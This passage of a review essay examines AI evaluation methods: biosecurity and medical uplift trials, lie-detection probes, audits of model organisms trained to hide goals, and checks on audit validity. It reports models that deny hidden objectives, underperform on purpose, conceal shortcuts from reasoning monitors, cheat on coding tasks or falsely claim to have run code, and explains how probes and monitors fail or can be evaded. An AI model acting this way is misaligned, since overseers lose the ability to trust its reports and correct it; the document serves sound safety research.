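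The study found an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but reports it as people with AI being 4.16 times more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. Accuracy with AI was therefore about three and a half times as high. This is close to the odds ratio because right answers were rare. Starting from an accuracy of 50%, the same odds ratio would give 81%, which is 1.6 times as high.

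The design was less strict than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice benchmarks, alternating between working with AI and without it. Results on six of the eight benchmarks therefore depend on the same ten people, although each answered many questions. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but what people learned from AI on one task could help them on the next. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one long task each, and the researchers assigned them at random.

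Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken. On the virology troubleshooting test, they scored 28%, against 22% for experts and 5% for beginners with only the internet. The comparison with experts is uncertain, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the beginners may well have had longer.

The models often did better without a person. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49% and beginners with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about research tasks, the figures were 61% and 42%. Beginners with AI did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on this benchmark early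 because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain much of the difference between their results. The tasks probably explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues measured success with benchmark questions, which a beginner can do well on by copying the model's answer, whereas laboratory work has no final answer to copy. Their study therefore tests how much of a model's benchmark performance a beginner can reproduce by using it, and beginners reproduced a good deal of it, though far from all.

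### Why did AI help so little in the laboratory?

Perhaps AI helped and the trial was too small to detect it. The team expected about 19% of the control group to finish, in which case 75 people per group would have been enough. At the actual rate of 6.6%, a trial this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would require more than 400 people per group. Toxicologists have the same problem with no-observed-effect concentrations, which can have real effects that the test failed to detect.

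The trial also had no positive control, such as a third group that could ask an experienced biologist for advice. If even that group had rarely finished in eight weeks, the low success rate with AI would be stronger evidence that the tasks were hard than that the models were unhelpful.

A second explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. Many biologists believe it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques demonstrated.

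The results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. AI users had their largest lead in growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye. They fell slightly behind in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right materials from information on a screen. The team had assumed the opposite, a small gain for growing cells and a large one for assembling DNA.

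In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, argue that people group together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They point to the thousands of students who learn laboratory skills every year, but most of those students have teachers. The participants in the trial had none. After about 150 hours, nearly half of the control group still could not grow cells to the required standard, so although basic skills may be learnable in weeks, evidently not everyone can learn them that quickly alone.

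Participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong, and some people hardly used AI at all. Righetti points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, so it may underestimate what practised users could achieve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

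The trial offers only weak evidence on whether better use of AI would have helped. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. That could mean better use would not have helped, but people who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Prior biology experience made no clear difference either, but the team had deliberately recruited people with very little of it.

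### Wrong advice

The last explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already found signs of this. In the DNA task, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group did, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

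In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at the DNA task. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer and had to get right for the hands-on work to succeed.

According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. The low success rate at this hands-on stage made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

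Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct. They therefore checked what each of the 60 people had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 had reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original figure.

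The researchers say that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, and they are right to be cautious, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. In that case, the others would have done worse than 41% even with a good plan. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that would be about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. Bad planning could therefore have turned a substantial advantage into a slight disadvantage on this task. The effect on the main outcome would be smaller, because people also had to produce a virus, which few of them did.

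Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they respond much better to badly written questions. This weakens the case for treating poor prompting as a fixed property of beginners, since a question that is too unclear for one model may be clear enough for the next. It also makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models. The forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026 now looks low, but the evidence of better advice at the planning stage comes from a targeted measurement, and only another trial could show how many more people would finish.

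Such trials are rare. Hong and colleagues report that earlier laboratory experiments of this kind had ten or fewer participants. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still based its contrast between physical and digital tasks on these two studies. Active Site's trial took long enough that four new leading models appeared while it was running, and Active Site plans to repeat it.

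### Chatbots and medical decisions

A large trial in medicine shows that a good model can fail to help people even when the task requires no manual skill. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two short descriptions of a medical problem, as if it had happened at home, then listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. They collected 600 responses for each group, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the results.

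Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models almost always named at least one of these conditions. When members of the public used the models instead, success fell at two stages.

| Stage | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
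|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% for every model |

The first fall is related to what people told the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, though seven of those people supplied more information later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

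The second fall happened after the model had mentioned the right condition. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using AI (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of AI users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using them did so no more than 44% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

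These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Real patients would know more about their own condition and have a stronger reason to describe it fully, though they might be frightened or confused.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict results with users, which the laboratory trial could not do because its participants switched freely between models. The researchers took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on the questions for each scenario with the success of the people who had used that model in the same scenario. Across these 30 combinations of model and scenario, the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions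 while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. With only three models, the trial provides little evidence about whether a much better model would help people more. It does show that a high exam score on a topic did not indicate that the public could use the model safely for that topic.

It is cheaper to replace the people with a language model that plays the patient, much as τ-Bench uses a simulated airline customer. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, the simulated patients did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. A simulated user presumably gives fuller descriptions and follows advice more reliably than a person, so evaluators who rely on simulated users could easily miss both failures the trial found.

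## What can probes of a model's internals show that its behaviour cannot, and the reverse?

Benchmarks, logs and uplift trials all record what a model or its users did. If a model with a hidden goal denies having one, these tests record the same denial that an honest model without one would give. A probe might tell the two models apart, because it reads the numbers inside a model while the model answers. Researchers have mostly tried this on lies. In 2026 several teams tested probes trained on one kind of lie against other kinds, and the probes often failed to recognise them.

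### How to build a linear probe

Probes became popular as a way to study language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tested whether a network's activations revealed such things as the length of a sentence. A lie probe uses much the same method.

1. Collect labelled examples, such as 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers.
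2. Run each example through the model and record its activations. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, h, often thousands of numbers long.
3. Fit the weights. The probe computes z = w·h + b and converts it into a probability, p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With y = 1 for a lie and y = 0 for an honest answer, a computer adjusts w and b to minimise the total of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] over all the examples. For an honest answer, this penalty is 0.9 if p is 0.6 and 4.6 if p is 0.99, so confident mistakes cost the most.
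4. Choose a threshold, for example the value of p that only 1% of honest answers exceed.
5. Test the probe on new examples, preferably of a different kind from the ones in training.

Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. If the threshold is 0.9, this answer doesn't trigger an alarm, although the probe rates it as probably a lie.

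### Why a high score can still mean mostly false alarms

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

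AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common lies are, which is convenient for comparing probes. It also means that AUROC can't tell us how many alarms will be right. Take an invented probe with an AUROC of 0.98, and suppose that the scores of lies and of honest answers follow two bell curves of the same width. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probe catches about 72% of lies. Here is how it would do on 100,000 answers:

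| Lies among 100,000 answers | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,200 | 900 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 990 | 42% |
| 100 | 72 | 999 | 7% |
| 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

Real probe scores can give much worse results than scores that follow bell curves. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents with almost the same AUROC, 0.979. It caught only 18.9% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, about one alarm in 54 would be correct at the 1% threshold.

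The false-alarm rate in that study is also per turn, and an agent may take many turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest session of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one at the 1% threshold. The researchers replayed the Gemini agents' sessions through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations, so they measured how GLM processed the text. That may be useful to an auditor who can't access Gemini's internals, but it isn't evidence about them.

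### The 2025 deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues. They had a model make the same simple factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens.

The study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction does not change how the probe ranks the answers, so the AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

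Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for their version of the probe on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. A 1% false-alarm rate on requests for recipes and summaries may not hold for honest answers to an accusing question, which is where an auditor would use the probe.

### Lies of a different kind

A model that lies because its instructions tell it to may differ internally from one that learned to lie in training. To study the second kind, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Researchers call deliberately flawed models like these "model organisms". One behaviour was inventing academic citations, and another was doing badly at maths questions asked in English.

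Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of lies. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores therefore still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on everyday requests no longer worked well.

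Training does not fully explain this failure, because the probe did almost as badly when Cooney and colleagues produced one of the hidden behaviours by instruction alone. They also built a probe that reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie?" This probe did well on the instructed version of the behaviour and much worse on the trained version, so training does seem responsible for that difference.

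Lie detectors can also be less reliable on spontaneous lies, which are the ones a safety evaluator most wants to find. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, but the range fell to 0.53 to 0.72 for deception that no instruction had asked for. The lower range rests on fewer examples, because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous.

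Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had more success with a larger training set in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model knowingly said something false, usually by contradicting an earlier part of the same conversation. They also tried probes that combine activations from many layers and tokens. They tested these probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work, which had been trained to deny a hidden goal. Their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models.

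Probes can therefore improve on the poor results of 2025-style probes. But Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a much simpler method too. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie, regardless of which it would have said. This also had a median AUROC of 0.91. It needs access to the model's output probabilities but no trained probe, so it is less clear how much the activations add in this test.

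### What a probe misses

A probe can only test for properties that somebody has labelled, and it may learn a correlate of the property instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checked eight earlier probes for such correlates.

The researchers had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. One version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the false answers always followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction. When they put both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

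In another test, researchers asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6, in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". On questions like this, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction as more honest than the right answer that didn't. Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance on these questions, apparently because they had learned, at least in part, to detect whether a model was following instructions.

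Some of these failures depend on how we define a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant self, even when someone asked it to play a role. A person who asked the model to play a flat-earther would hardly feel deceived. The failure on the test with brackets is harder to excuse, because 7 + 6 is 13 whatever role the model plays.

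The researchers then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that obedience and truth no longer went together. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.976 with the shared role-play instruction and 1.000 on the tests for correlates, though the researchers had designed its training data with those correlates in mind. Passing these tests does not guarantee that a probe is reliable. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for correlates but had an AUROC of 0.171 with the shared instruction, so some other correlate must have affected its scores.

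A probe can also be accurate without explaining anything the model does. It may read sentence length from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use sentence length for anything. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

To check whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. For example, they can subtract the part of h that lies along the probe's weights:

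h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

Then w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the model was probably using the information. If it doesn't change, the model may not have been using the information, or there may be a second copy elsewhere in its activations.

The labels that mark a model's statements as lies can also be wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have learned that the sky is green, or learned to say so by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A low probe score on those models could mean that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to find. Proving what a model believes is itself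 a form of lie detection, so researchers can build positive controls only from lies they already have some way to detect.

### The same words from different causes

Behavioural evidence has a different gap, in that it can fail to show whether a statement is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denials were lies. With the models' written reasoning removed, a reader could not distinguish the lies from the honest denials using the transcripts, but a probe could.

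A language model that judges transcripts cannot detect lies that depend on what the model being tested knows, however capable the judge is. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), such a judge was the strongest detector overall on one collection of lie-detection tests, but it could not detect these lies.

A probe can also miss a hidden goal, as happened with one model in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study. The researchers trained it to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With users on the free plan, it behaved like the original model. When the instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions described the user as being on the free plan, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2%, no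 more than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may, in some sense, not believe it has the goal when the user is on the free plan.

An auditor who tested only the free plan would therefore have found nothing with either behavioural tests or the probe. The probe measures the model's state during a given conversation, so someone still has to find a conversation that elicits the goal.

A well-chosen behavioural test can sometimes expose a model's hidden belief without access to its internals. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. The model denied knowing when asked directly. But when asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms of the past participle and adjective, which depend on the speaker's gender. A task that draws on the belief can reveal it even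 when a direct question fails, but only if someone already suspects the belief.

### Can any behavioural test show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly call for evidence of claims that behavioural tests can't verify, such as "this model has no hidden objective". A model that hides its objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so evaluators can't tell the two apart from a clean record. In a review of 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, they compare the access to a model that each one's evidence implicitly requires with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and find that the two often don't match. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so the review is less secure than the argument about hidden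 objectives.

Cherep and colleagues want AI agents to be tested as psychologists test people and animals, by changing their surroundings and watching what they do. An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it is hard to turn a finding about its internals into a description of what it will do in new ones. In one robotics study they describe, a very simple controller matched trained networks on the usual walking benchmarks. Without looking inside the networks, the researchers found that adding noise to the sensors made the trained networks do much worse, while the simple controller, which used no sensors, kept going. In an experiment of their own, Cherep and colleagues altered a web shopping environment and found that AI agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

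The two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

| Claim | Seth and Sankarapu | Cherep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests can reveal what a system is able to do | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to find something shows that it is absent | No, for hidden properties | No |
| Claims that a hidden objective is absent need internal evidence | Yes, although today's methods are not mature enough alone | Not argued; they call internal methods complementary |
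| Internal findings can support claims about behaviour in new surroundings | Worth testing for narrow claims | Difficult |

They differ, then, on the last two claims. The strongest reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that a clean record is weak evidence only if the model hides extremely well. By Bayes' rule, a clean record multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by

P(clean record, given a hidden objective) / P(clean record, given none)

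Suppose that a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1% of test scenarios, and that a model without one would never appear to have one. The first model would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 independent scenarios, so a clean record would reduce the odds of a hidden objective about twentyfold. If the first model never revealed its objective, a clean record would leave the odds unchanged. Seth and Sankarapu can answer that nobody knows how often the models that matter most would reveal a hidden objective, and that a model able to recognise a test may reveal one less often during testing than afterwards. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it limits the value of a clean record as evidence without reducing it to zero.

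Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is also open to doubt. It is a voluntary trial in which a developer supplies a probe, an experiment showing that disabling certain components changes the model's behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the result, whether or not it matched the developer's. The experiment on components would help show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

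They suggest a minimum AUROC of 0.95 for the probe. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that just meets this minimum catches only half of the cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The Bird Labs model poses a bigger problem, because a probe could pass the trial and still detect nothing unusual until the right customer appeared. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other tools.

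Seth and Sankarapu respond to this objection by accepting that internal evidence could become as fragile as behavioural evidence. If the trial fails, they say, governments should ask developers for narrower claims. They would also revise their view if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release. This is a fair test of the disagreement, and Cherep and colleagues' programme could try to meet it.

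### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text is part of the model's output, though it looks like a view of its internals. The model produces it token by token, like its answers, and training can change what the model writes. An activation probe instead reads the activations behind the text.

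Training sometimes puts pressure on a model's written reasoning by mistake, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite such accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If training penalises shortcuts, such as writing special code to pass a test, based on the written reasoning, the model may openly discuss fewer shortcuts but still take as many as before.

That is possible because the rate of openly discussed shortcuts combines two things:

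P(openly discussed shortcut) = P(shortcut) × P(discussed, given a shortcut)

A penalty on the left-hand side can work by lowering either factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. If training cuts the mentions to 10, the monitor records a fall of two thirds, although the model still takes 40 shortcuts. Giving up a shortcut may reduce the model's reward on the task, while leaving it out of the reasoning reduces that reward little or not at all, so training may well favour leaving it out.

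To prevent this, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this policy from Google's safety report on the model of that name.

A probe could fail in the same way if a developer trained a model to lower the probe's score. The model might stop lying, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer recognised its lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* offers limited reassurance. After using a lie detector in training, the researchers fitted a new one to the finished models' activations and found about the same rate of undetected deception, so the original detector had not understated it. But during training they had scored answers using the original model's activations, which training could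 not alter. If a developer instead scored the activations of the model being trained, those activations could change in ways that evade the probe.

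## How is a behavioural test of an AI system shown to be valid?

Evaluators can check a behavioural test much as toxicologists check a bioassay. They can ask whether it detects a known problem, whether it gives a negative result when there is no problem, whether graders agree, and whether a second run gives the same result. They also need to know whether the test situations are realistic and whether the results predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The evidence is fairly good for the earlier checks and much weaker for the later ones.

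### Finding a planted problem

For a positive control, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether auditors can find it. In an early example, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. Three of four human teams found it. But people can audit such a model only once, because afterwards they know what is hidden.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the exercise as often as they liked. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess. This produced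 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of several tools:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text, with no chat format.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
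- In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply.

On their own, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. They helped when another model generated many varied prompts for them, as in the "assisted" rows below.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
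| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

An audit method has no single detection rate, because the way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

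Petri's low score is partly due to its standard scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that defer too readily to users, compared with 17 runs without them. But the summaries made it worse at identifying models with a strong concern for animal welfare (37 runs with them, 60 without), apparently because it followed up Petri's leads and explored less on its own.

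### Staying quiet when nothing is wrong

AuditBench does not measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses even if it has found nothing. A successful run can therefore contain nine wrong guesses. Some tools also create false leads. When the researchers adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, it often reported misbehaviour that it did not engage in.

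Measuring a test's false alarms requires comparison with a model that hasn't been given the behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for an automated testing tool of the same name. A researcher describes a behaviour to the tool, and language models invent scenarios, play the user and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The team gave Claude models written instructions to adopt ten odd behaviours and compared each with the same model without the instructions, using 50 conversations for each.

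For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom distinguished the ordinary model from the version instructed to show the behaviour. The exception was self-promotion. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the test result was correct and the ordinary model was not a suitable control for that behaviour.

Behaviour that follows an instruction is probably easy to bring out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by training five small models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. In that situation, for example, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also trained five controls that behaved well throughout.

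The team tried ten standard attacks on all ten models, generating 100 responses for each attack on each model. The attacks produced bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the misbehaving models and the controls. An auditor without a control could easily have mistaken those responses for evidence of a hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues had more success with a different method. They trained a small part of each model, typically 3% to 25% of its adjustable numbers, on blatant examples of the bad behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour in hiding learned to show it openly sooner than its control did. To compare behaviours that differ in how easily models learn them, they calculated

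R = score after training a fraction of the numbers / score after training all of them

If R is close to 1, a little training brought out nearly everything that full training could. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must name the behaviour and find something to compare it with. The team did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

An outside check of Petri gave a clearer result. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports on a comparison between ordinary models and versions with their safety training removed. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.99, which is close to perfect, for the auditors and judges that worked reliably. However, a model without its safety training is also about the easiest problem to find.

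### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A test that detects planted behaviours may not detect other kinds, just as a method that recovers pollutants added to clean water may not recover them from other water. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually throughout training. Planted behaviours can also be faint. Kane and colleagues screened AuditBench models for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, and worked with seven.

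Some natural behaviours can be used for testing, though. Other researchers had already found that Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress in long conversations and that Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Kane and colleagues tested whether their method would identify these behaviours. When they trained 5% of the adjustable numbers in Qwen, R was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

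This suggests that a method developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones. But, as with lie probes, researchers can run this check only on behaviours already found, which excludes goals that a model conceals well.

### Do graders agree?

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge models that score automated audits by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing the results with the scores from 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the hand scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

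A rank correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could correlate perfectly with the human graders and still put many harmless transcripts over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most consistently on the low and high scores.

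Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used three judges from different companies to score Petri audits. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the behaviour, so the judges disagreed 25% to 37% as much as they would have by chance. This is moderate agreement. It doesn't show that the judges were right, because the study had no human graders.

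Some checks against human graders use very few cases. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed ten audits for each judge. One judge matched the person in all eight cases the person could decide, but a judge that was wrong 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.69⁸). The paper sensibly treats the check as a way to catch badly faulty judges, not as a measurement of their error rate.

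Human graders may not agree with each other either. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a tool for assessing code changes written by AI agents. The tool failed to reach 80% agreement with human raters, a threshold its developers had set in advance. But the human raters barely agreed among themselves. Their kappa was 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the developers had required at least 0.61. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate the tool is, because the human ratings were not a reliable standard to compare it with.

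### Does the result repeat?

A judge may also give different scores to the same transcript. Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. They also reran each scenario five times from the start. Scenarios with an average score near either end of the scale gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied more, partly because scores that average close to 1 or 10 have little room to vary.

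Changing the auditor can matter far more than repeating the test. Slater and colleagues had two auditor models use Petri to test whether Grok 4.5 would cheat on impossible coding tasks. They varied the material they gave the auditors and ran 20 conversations for each combination. Judges scored cheating from 1 to 10.

| Material given to the auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
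|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real codebase | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Records of the tested model on a similar benchmark | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model was tested throughout, but its average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1. Most of the rise in cheating also occurred when the auditors were given only the benchmark's abstract, without its records. The auditors had apparently learned how to set up a tempting task, but little about Grok in particular.

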